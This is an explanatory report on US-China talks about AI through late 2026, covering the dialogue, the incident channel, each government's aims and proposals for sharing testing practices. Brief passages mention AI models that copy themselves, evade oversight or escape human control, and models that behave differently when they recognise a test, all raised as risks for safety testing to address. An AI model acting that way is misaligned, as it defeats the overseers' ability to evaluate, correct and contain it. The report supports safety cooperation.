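# What the United States and China could agree on next about AI

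## What the United States and China have agreed on AI so far

The United States and China opened official talks on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2024 and resumed them in September 2026, more than two years later. The talks mainly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American and Chinese companies develop most of these models. By early December 2026, the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Their leaders had also agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the US Treasury secretary, they later agreed that humans should also take part in major military decisions. None of these understandings is legally binding.

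The firmness of an understanding between governments depends partly on the text that records it. After a meeting, each government usually publishes its own summary, called a readout, which doesn't need the other's approval, so the two readouts may differ. A joint statement is a single text that both governments negotiate and issue. A government that goes back on a joint statement loses credibility but breaks no law. A binding agreement, such as a treaty, creates obligations under international law, and governments normally sign it and obtain any approval their constitutions require. On AI, the United States and China have so far produced only readouts and officials' spoken accounts, with no joint statement of their own and no binding agreement.

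### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai trace the two countries' dialogue on AI to November 2023, when President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in San Francisco and agreed that their governments should talk about the technology. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Diplomats call official talks between governments Track I. The two delegations discussed the risks of AI, global governance mechanisms and other matters of mutual concern, according to *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026).

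The talks produced little. Each side published a readout, but according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, they led to no joint statement, cooperation project or new rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute in Washington, attributes the failure to mismatched delegations. The Americans brought technical experts who wanted to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy officials who mainly wanted US export controls lifted. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a study from one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, is slightly more positive and calls the outcomes modest.

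The two governments agreed to arrange a second round of dialogue, according to a readout reproduced in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, but the Biden administration left office without holding one.

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders and affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government included this in its own readout. The newsletter AI Safety in China, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva talks with this result, although the leaders reached it at their own meeting six months later.

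After Geneva the two governments did not formally discuss AI risk again until 2026. Unofficial contact continued through what diplomats call Track II, in which experts who often advise their governments, some of them former officials, meet. One such project pairs the Brookings Institution in Washington with a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) dates their work together to October 2019. Another is a dialogue on the digital economy under the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025), whose participants agreed in October 2025 that AI poses systemic risks no single country can address alone. They titled their text a "consensus agreement", but it commits only the people who took part. Track II is useful largely because participants can try out wording that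 officials are not ready to defend, and either government can ignore the result.

### Beijing, May 2026

President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. During the visit, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the television channel CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking". In a fuller version of his remarks printed by Domino Theory, he said they would set up a "protocol" on best practices so that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". A non-state actor is a person or group acting for no government, such as a criminal or terrorist group. Keeping a model from such groups is easier when a company runs it on its own servers, because the company can refuse customers. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and neither government can recall the copies.

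On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Guo did not mention a protocol or non-state actors. A dialogue is a weaker commitment than a protocol because it requires the governments only to meet, while a protocol implies written procedures with a stated purpose. Bessent later ranked the planned "AI protocols" among the three most important achievements of the trip, according to AI Safety in China, which found no detail on scope in the official Chinese announcement.

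According to the same newsletter, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University had already called a sweeping framework unrealistic and proposed narrow subjects, such as technical exchanges on safety evaluation and a way to communicate about AI incidents. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state-linked think tank, cited Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, as a sign of how fast the risks were growing.

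Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start. In late July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the two sides were aiming for September, before Xi's visit to the United States. Quartz (2026), citing the same report, reported that Bessent would lead the American delegation but that the dates, participants and agenda were still undecided.

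### New York and Washington, September 2026

The talks took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, as part of a trade negotiation. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Bessent led the American side with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in a single sentence at the end of a report on economic matters. Bessent called the day "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). Four days later, China's commerce ministry described the AI talks as the first under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, then in its eighth round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had already held AI talks in Geneva, but now the officials who negotiate tariffs and market access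 were handling the subject.

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. On the 24th he told Trump that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and together guard against malicious use of the technology. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that when Trump was asked about regulating advanced AI, he said he would "leave it exactly where it is". It also quotes Greer as saying that the summit had brought "no specific new AI developments".

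At 11:29 p.m. Washington time on the 25th, the administration posted a fact sheet with a passage on AI, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese government released its own list of eight "deliverables and understandings" on the 26th, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives it in full. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two AI passages together. Most of the visible difference between the passages comes from the Trump administration's use of the term "super intelligence" (SI) for AI.

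| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
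| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The passages are so similar that officials had very probably settled the wording together. But each government published its own version, so the result falls just short of a joint statement. The White House treated the dialogue as already existing, while the Chinese version describes an agreement to establish it. "By November" is also looser than "in November", since a meeting in October would have satisfied only the first.

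The two governments' accounts also differ on what to call AI. The White House announced that the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout, and on 28 September Guo still referred to an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" (Xinhua, 2026, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*). If Xi accepted the American term, his government had not started using it by then.

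Greer's remark seems to conflict with the fact sheet that appeared soon afterwards, but he was most likely talking about what the leaders' meeting had added. The decision to hold a dialogue dated from May. Bessent had concentrated on the incident channel in the talks the weekend before the summit, according to Berkowitz, and Greer had been part of the delegation. Both items therefore needed only the leaders' endorsement when Trump and Xi met. Neither placed a new rule on any AI developer, which fits Trump's wish to leave regulation alone. This explanation is inferred from the dates, and the quotation comes from a small AI news site.

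The incident channel is a confidence-building measure, a step such as notification or data exchange that reduces misunderstanding without limiting weapons or technology. Governments can often accept such measures when they cannot agree on limits, because neither side gives up a capability. In September the two sides agreed on little beyond the channel's existence. Berkowitz noted that nobody had specified which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other.

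The Chinese list also includes, separately from the AI item, an agreement between the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Such a memorandum usually has no legal force, but both sides sign it, so it would be firmer than anything they have yet produced on AI. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), found no major breakthrough in the summit as a whole. It also quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level and crisis-management arrangements as an attempt to make stability between the two countries more durable.

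### Shenzhen in November, and Miami next

People on the Chinese negotiating side said time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific questions in November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The commentary proposed three subjects. The two sides could first agree on how to classify and grade AI risks, since they cannot coordinate if they mean different things by a "major risk". They could then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should follow if one side failed to report. The third proposal was to give other countries more of a voice.

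On 10 November Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been conversations "at a technical level" but there was nothing to announce, and he called the matter "a work in progress", in IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). In a speech the same day, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for prompt alerts about serious incidents, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted a week later that public statements still had not specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

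Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at that year's summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) relies on his account. That is weaker evidence than there is for the Lima commitment, which both governments put in writing.

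It is unclear whether the AI dialogue itself met in November. No source reports a separate session, its participants or its results. The leaders' meeting may have been the promised exchange. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had interpreted the White House wording that way in September, and Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange may instead have been the technical conversations that Rubio mentioned, or the session may have been delayed. On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still described the next dialogue as set for that month, but a caption is weak evidence, and an editor may have copied it from an earlier story.

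The next fixed date is the December summit of the Group of 20 large economies, which the United States is hosting at Trump's golf club in Doral, near Miami. Trump and Xi said in September that they intended to attend each other's summits, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). A meeting in Doral would be their fourth of the year, and Rubio expects AI to come up.

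## What each government says it wants from an AI agreement

American officials say they want to keep the most powerful AI models away from criminals and terrorists, compare methods for testing them, and hear quickly about serious incidents. They also want to keep the US lead in AI and avoid international regulation. Chinese officials say they want AI to remain under human control. They also want the rules to treat China as an equal, and they want developing countries to help write them. The two governments describe the dangers in similar terms but disagree about who should set the rules.

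These aims come from speeches, interviews, press briefings and domestic policy documents, which carry different weight. A president can overrule a minister, while a foreign ministry spokesperson states a position the government has already settled. A scholar at a Chinese state university does not speak for the government, even if officials read the scholar's work.

### American aims

Bessent's first stated aim, in May 2026, was to keep powerful models from non-state actors. The immediate cause was Anthropic's Mythos, which had exposed serious weaknesses in the software of banks and other companies. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that US officials feared criminals or terrorists could use it to disrupt the financial system. The Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to repair the weaknesses, which helps explain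 why the Treasury secretary became the main American voice on AI talks with China.

Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), written by three research assistants, observes that Bessent's protocol would counter non-state actors without constraining how the two governments use AI. It would leave out military and intelligence uses, where the two governments have most reason to distrust each other. By September Bessent had a longer list, saying that future discussions could cover how to respond to autonomous AI agents that nobody can control, and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

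Bessent told CNBC in May that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead in AI, and that this lead was why Beijing was interested in guardrails. He doubted that the two countries would be talking if China were ahead. He also said the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI and then "roll those out to the world", as Lawder reported. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On this view, an agreement would partly be a way to spread American rules while American companies are still ahead.

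Before the September summit, Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators believed Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage. The Fudan University researchers interpret Bessent's remarks as a first public admission that China is a peer competitor, and they doubt that the American lead is large. They cite Stanford University's AI Index, which found that in March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a ranking based on which of two answers people prefer. They also cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January that leading Chinese models were only months behind.

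Neither figure settles the matter. People's preferences between two answers are a poor measure of a model's ability to find software flaws, which is what had alarmed the Treasury. Even a lead of a few months matters if one new model can make banks urgently repair their systems. Each government credits its own strength for the other's interest in talks, and public statements cannot show which is right. The answer affects how long the talks are likely to last. If Bessent is right, China will have less reason to negotiate as it catches up, but if both governments mainly fear the same dangers, a smaller gap makes talks more useful, because both countries would then have models that a criminal group would want.

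Bessent gave a fuller account in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on 10 November. Besides the exchange of testing practices and the alert channel, he wanted the two sides to compare ways of keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He also hoped the dialogue would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. According to Newsroom America's summary, each country would use the alert channel to report serious incidents involving "its models". That wording leaves unclear whether a country would also have to report an attack that used another country's model.

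Everything on this list is an exchange of information, so an American company could learn how Chinese laboratories test for dangerous abilities and still release whatever it liked. Bessent told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. But he did not present the list as final, saying that advances in the technology would create a need to work on new areas of risk.

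Trump has limited what the United States could agree to. In May he said that he and Xi had discussed possibly working together on AI guardrails. In September he was reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve US leadership. On 19 November he told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management.

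News outlets differ on what he said next. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on the White House press pool, has him opposing "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) has "globalist regulation", in Turkish, and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) also has him opposing global regulation. Someone may have misheard. "Globalist" would mean he was objecting to regulation by international bodies, which leaves room for a deal between two countries, while "robust" would exclude strict rules of any kind. Bessent's list fits either version because it regulates nobody. A binding limit on models would be hard to reconcile with "robust" and possibly with "globalist" too. Trump does not reject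 every international rule, since in 2025 he offered to use AI to help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention.

The administration's main policy document on AI, America's AI Action Plan, was published in July 2025, before the talks. It treats China as a competitor and does not propose an agreement with it. The plan recommends exporting American AI to allies, enforcing export controls more strictly and countering Chinese influence in the international bodies that set AI standards. It also recommends that the government evaluate frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that work could supply the testing practices Bessent wants to exchange. But the plan also encourages American companies to release open-weight models. Unless companies withhold the most dangerous models, this conflicts with Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models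 from non-state actors.

### Chinese aims

Xi has most consistently asked for human control of AI. At the White House on 24 September, he said the two leading AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026). He repeated the point in Shenzhen in November, calling on the two countries to work together to prevent AI security risks. EconoTimes noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of that meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

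"Human control" may mean that a person decides whether to launch a nuclear weapon. It may also mean preventing loss of control, where an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. In China it could also cover the state's supervision of what companies' models produce. Bessent's phrase about human judgement is almost the same and just as broad, so both governments can endorse the principle without settling what it requires.

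Xi is calling for cooperation on AI safety but not for AI to slow down, though the press often presents him and Trump as opposites, as in Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). At the APEC summit where he made that call, Xi also described the digital economy and AI as "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged the region's economies to use AI to upgrade their industries, according to Prokerala. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, similarly combined safety with progress in May, when he proposed that the two countries "race to the top" on safety and "check brakes before setting off", as AI Safety in China reported.

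Beijing also asks for reciprocity. On 28 September Guo, the foreign ministry spokesperson, described the AI dialogue as part of a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to The Express Tribune. Bessent said in his November speech that both presidents wanted a relationship built on "balance and reciprocity", but he was mostly discussing tariffs, farm purchases and access to the Chinese market. Guo did not explain what reciprocity would require on AI, but at the least it seems incompatible with Bessent's plan to write American practices and values into the rules and then extend them to everyone else. The Fudan University researchers also connect fairness with chips, and regard American export controls as a test of both sides' sincerity.

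Chinese officials have expressed a wish to include developing countries in their statements about the United Nations. Guo said the UN should have a central role in building "a fairer and more equitable global AI governance system". In July Xi had called for shared governance rules and technical standards at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. China formed AI partnerships there with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times. These partnerships give poorer countries access to AI and a part in discussions that richer countries dominate. They may also spread Chinese models and standards, much as the American plan is meant to spread American ones. An alert channel between the United States and China does nothing for other countries, so China is likely to keep pursuing their inclusion elsewhere whatever the two governments agree.

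Chinese officials have described the risks in more detail at home. In September 2025 a national cybersecurity standards committee and China's computer emergency response centre published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which is non-binding guidance. The framework warns that AI could give extremist groups knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it adds preventing loss of control to the principles of the 2024 version. These dangers are close to the ones Bessent listed a year later. The framework also sets out how to grade risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. Chinese officials therefore already had a grading scheme when the commentator linked to China's state broadcaster proposed in November 2026 that the two countries begin by grading AI risks together.

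### Scholars close to the Chinese government

Chinese scholars often explain what official phrases leave vague. Cai Cuihong is deputy director of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University. On 14 May 2026, during Trump's visit to Beijing, she set out three conditions for cooperation, which AI Safety in China summarised in English.

Cai's first condition is reciprocity. She would have the two countries exchange incident reports, methods of evaluating models and techniques for detecting deepfakes. The exchange would also cover red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. But she says China would not accept being "folded passively" into assessment or compliance frameworks that the United States had defined alone. Bessent's remark about American values, made the same day, describes roughly the arrangement she rejects.

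She also wants cooperation limited to high-risk subjects such as cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud, loss of control, the use of AI in nuclear command, and the protection of critical infrastructure like power, water, hospitals and banks. She does not want either side to use AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange or the movement of researchers. This condition would protect much of what China gains from the present openness of AI research. It could also conflict with the American aim of keeping models from non-state actors, because it would protect open-source models.

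Cai's last condition is openness, meaning that a few technological powers should not run AI governance by themselves and that the Global South must take part.

Two of the conditions, reciprocity and a fairer global system, match the official line. Guo spoke of both in September, four months after Cai's article. Cai may have influenced officials, but a simpler explanation is that she and they used language already familiar in Chinese diplomacy. The list of subjects and the warning about open-source models are her own views, not Beijing's negotiating position. AI Safety in China likewise notes that the views of all the Chinese experts it summarises help shape the domestic debate but are not government policy.

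Those experts also disagree with one another. In an essay published the day before Cai's, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations argued that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and convening power to lead the world towards an effective framework, which is closer to the club of major powers that Cai opposes. Zhou Bo of Tsinghua University takes a position between the two in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). He thinks the two leading countries should discuss the risks and, if possible, develop common rules, but he also praises China's work on open-source AI and training in the Global South.

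Scholars' proposals can still be an early sign of what officials will accept. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the two governments to revive their official dialogue. They agreed to do so in May, though this one case does not show that he persuaded anyone.

### What the two countries' documents have in common

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of what the two countries write about AI for their own citizens and companies. It compares 44 documents collected in April 2024, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American, including laws, standards, government orders, company white papers and the technical reports that accompany new models. It leaves out international declarations to focus on each country's domestic position, where diplomacy has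 less effect on the wording.

Researchers fluent in both languages went through the documents line by line and assigned passages to categories of risk and governance adapted from a Georgetown University database. This produced 430 quotations, 241 Chinese and 189 American. Two authors then independently graded how far the countries overlapped in each category and settled their disagreements by discussion. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" that there was some overlap but also key differences, and "weak" that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases. The researchers did not calculate how often coders agreed, so the grades are expert judgements.

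| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; systems that people cannot interpret; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking |
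| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The overlap is strongest on ordinary product safety, which hardly needs an agreement between presidents. It is moderate on "dangerous capabilities", the category that covers most of the subjects Bessent and Xi discuss. Both countries' documents mention chemical and biological weapons, but a Chinese standards committee added the subject to a draft standard in 2024 and removed it from a later draft. When a Chinese state-linked institute tested models, information on hazardous chemicals was one of more than 20 items it checked for, in the same category as gambling and pornography. The institute wanted to know whether models produce forbidden content, while American officials were asking about uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using an AI model. Siddiqui and colleagues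 also found some Chinese concern about models that copy themselves or evade oversight, but far more discussion of such models in the United States.

This difference affects Bessent's proposal to exchange testing practices. Both countries want developers to test models before release, and both want standard tests. But a model can pass a test for forbidden content and still help a trained biologist with a difficult laboratory step, so the two sides would first have to agree on what to measure. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the governments discuss what to measure and how to keep advanced AI from non-state actors. Bessent's aims in 2026 are very similar.

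The comparison is dated, and it uses different kinds of sources for each country. Of the 189 American quotations, 161 come from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. Nearly half of the Chinese quotations come from companies. The study therefore largely compares Chinese companies and regulators with the Biden administration. China has probably narrowed the gap since 2024, because Framework 2.0 covers both weapons knowledge and loss of control. The American position on this point has changed more in tone than in substance, since Trump's officials also want to test models for national security risks.

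Even a current comparison could not show that the governments are willing to agree. Siddiqui and colleagues caution that dialogue would not necessarily be most valuable on the subjects where the two countries have common ground. Shared concern can also come from rivalry. For example, documents from both countries stress the need to protect a model's trained parameters from theft, but each government may well fear theft by the other. A joint effort would have to focus on thieves that threaten both, such as criminal hackers.

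The governments have also used the same words before. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) includes a collection of joint statements with American and Chinese participants. Some are Track II texts, in which scientists warned of catastrophic or even existential risks and called on leading developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 carries more weight because both governments signed it. They acknowledged that substantial risks could come from intentional misuse of frontier AI or from "unintended issues of control", but three years later they have not agreed on a limit for any AI model.

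## The case for sharing safety practices without bargaining

Some American experts think the talks can be useful even if they never produce limits on AI models. They want specialists from both countries to share how they test models and make them safer, with neither side promising anything in return. Other experts want the governments to prepare for crises first, or to negotiate limits and red lines, meaning behaviours or uses of AI that both sides declare unacceptable under any circumstances. Sharing safety practices is the closest of these proposals to official policy, since Bessent already expects an exchange of testing practices.

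MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) make this case most fully in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, which the Brookings Institution published in July. They want regular technical exchange on a short list of risks, without a treaty or traded concessions. They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that each country should reduce the risks for its own security, whatever the other does. In April, Knight and Singer (2026) had called for a shared understanding of the risks and shared best practices for reducing them in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*.

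### How the exchange would work

The two sides would start by choosing a few risks that engineers can treat as technical problems. The risks MacCarthy and Schonander suggest are cyberattacks, AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and reliability failures, such as defective code that damages critical infrastructure.

They would then compare ways of testing for those risks before a model's release. Knight and Singer propose that they share how to run a test but not the results. For example, each side could explain how it organises a red team, or how it uses other language models instead of human testers to cover more threats, but would withhold the tactics that made a model misbehave.

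Knight and Singer apply the same rule to laboratory studies of uplift, which measure whether researchers with different levels of experience do better at a task with an AI model's help than with published literature alone. The two governments could discuss laboratory security and which harmless experiments can stand in for dangerous ones, but not how experts get a model to help or what biological knowledge would make its help dangerous.

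The exchange would also cover ways to reduce the risks that tests reveal. Knight and Singer would limit this to tools outside the model, such as content filters and restrictions on use, because methods that require access to its inner workings could help a rival build better models. MacCarthy and Schonander would also include alignment, which means getting models to do what their users intend. Developers usually align a model by training it further, so Knight and Singer's limit would probably exclude much of that work.

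MacCarthy and Schonander want specialists from government agencies to meet regularly, and perhaps to contact each other between meetings when something urgent happens. There is some historical support for regular meetings. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren find that the two countries can sustain a dialogue when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in it.

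MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. They would include how to make open-weight models safer, which is difficult because users can remove a developer's safeguards. But they would not have the United States press China to restrict such models, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its companies.

### Why parallel action needs no verification

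Suppose the two governments agreed to delay every new model by three months. American companies would lose sales and perhaps their lead, and would do so for nothing if Chinese companies secretly ignored the delay. Each government would therefore want verification, a way to check that the other was keeping the agreement.

Parallel action avoids this problem because neither side's conduct depends on the other's. The US government fears attacks on American banks, so it has reason to test models for hacking ability whether or not China does. If Chinese officials exaggerated their precautions, the United States would have given up nothing in return. American engineers could also try a Chinese testing method on their own models to see whether it worked.

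Sheehan calls trust between the two countries unrealistic and unnecessary. Americans can't rely on Chinese officials' word that they take a risk seriously, but a detailed conversation often shows whether the other side has thought hard about it. He thinks such conversations would also ease the race between the two countries, because leaders who know nothing about the other side's precautions will assume it has none.

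MacCarthy and Schonander see the 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons as a model. They say the governments negotiated when and where to announce it, but neither made its own restraint conditional on the other's.

Parallel action can produce only the measures each country would take alone. Those probably include many tests, and they could include legal duties. In Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, and each government could impose such duties on its own companies. Parallel action would not produce a pause that each side would accept only if the other paused too. Sheehan thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now and treats them as a bonus, but he concedes that his approach might not be enough. MacCarthy and Schonander would consider red lines and release restrictions only after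 the exchange had restored some trust.

### What rivals can share safely

The most detailed assessment of the risks of sharing comes from Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* Its 22 authors, who include Singer, considered four ways in which joint work on AI safety could backfire:

- It could advance the most capable AI systems in general.
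- It could help a rival gain ground.
- It could expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's digital infrastructure.
- It could give a rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a way into shared software.

They then rated four areas of work against these risks. Verification research develops ways to confirm claims about AI, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Protocols are written procedures and standards, including definitions of an AI incident. Infrastructure means shared computers and software for safety research. Evaluations measure what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

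| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps a rival gain ground | Exposes other secrets | Allows harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

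Protocols carry little risk because they mostly record what both sides already know. Evaluations are riskier because testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model, and the techniques they use can also improve the product. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which improved results on many tasks and has since been built into some developers' systems. Joint testing could also give a rival access to the model itself.

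These ratings are a problem for the modest view, whose supporters most want to share evaluations. Knight and Singer's rule reduces this problem, because a description of how to organise a red team is closer to a protocol than to an evaluation. But general advice may also be less useful, and the study examines only risks, leaving the benefits for later research. The ratings are also the judgements of its authors, who do not advise against cooperating on the riskier areas.

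### Who sits in the room

The make-up of the delegations matters more in an exchange of practices than in a negotiation, because only someone who understands a test can explain it or judge another country's version. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American experts at Geneva in 2024. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the mismatch between the American and Chinese delegations let the discussion drift into politics and trade. Sheehan's method of judging the other side's understanding would also have failed there, because a diplomat's answers reveal little about what Chinese engineers know.

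Finance and trade officials took the lead in 2026. China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, joined He Lifeng at the September talks in New York, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Working-level teams continued the talks on the Monday and may have included technical specialists.

Senior economic officials have the authority to keep a dialogue going. At a Brookings event in October, Brookings fellow Kyle Chan said approval "from the top in China" mattered, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). But economic officials normally trade one concession for another, which supporters of sharing want to avoid. Greer said the New York talks did not cover export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, yet China has consistently wanted to reopen that subject, according to Stanciuc.

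Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, rejects any deal that eases chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety. Sheehan also opposes such a deal because he thinks a government that adopts safety measures as a concession will carry them out half-heartedly. Holding AI talks alongside trade talks also risks letting a quarrel over tariffs stop both. China has suspended talks because of unrelated disputes before, including climate talks after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022.

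MacCarthy and Schonander would send senior officials and technical experts together. Knight and Singer would also bring in researchers outside government who have close ties to it, such as members of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that includes Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab. Singer wants American officials to consult AI companies, which know their models best, while bearing in mind that the companies have their own interests.

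### Whether exchange changes anything

Critics doubt that talks without commitments will change what either country does. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who supports the dialogue, acknowledges that both governments may have reasons to talk and do nothing, since talks give them something to announce after a summit, make them look responsible, and can delay binding rules. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argued that the September talks should also consider the pace of frontier development. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants an agreement that places some constraints on both countries' AI.

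The record so far gives the critics some support. In April 2024, before the Geneva talks, an article in The Diplomat (2024) recommended sharing testing standards and procedures and called this politically achievable. By early December 2026, neither government had announced that this had happened.

Sheehan replies that the most important decisions about AI safety will be made within each country, so talks can help by informing the people who make those decisions. He told the Brookings event that the two sides could discuss how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build closed test environments that actually contain a model. Engineers in both countries need to solve these problems whether or not their governments sign an agreement.

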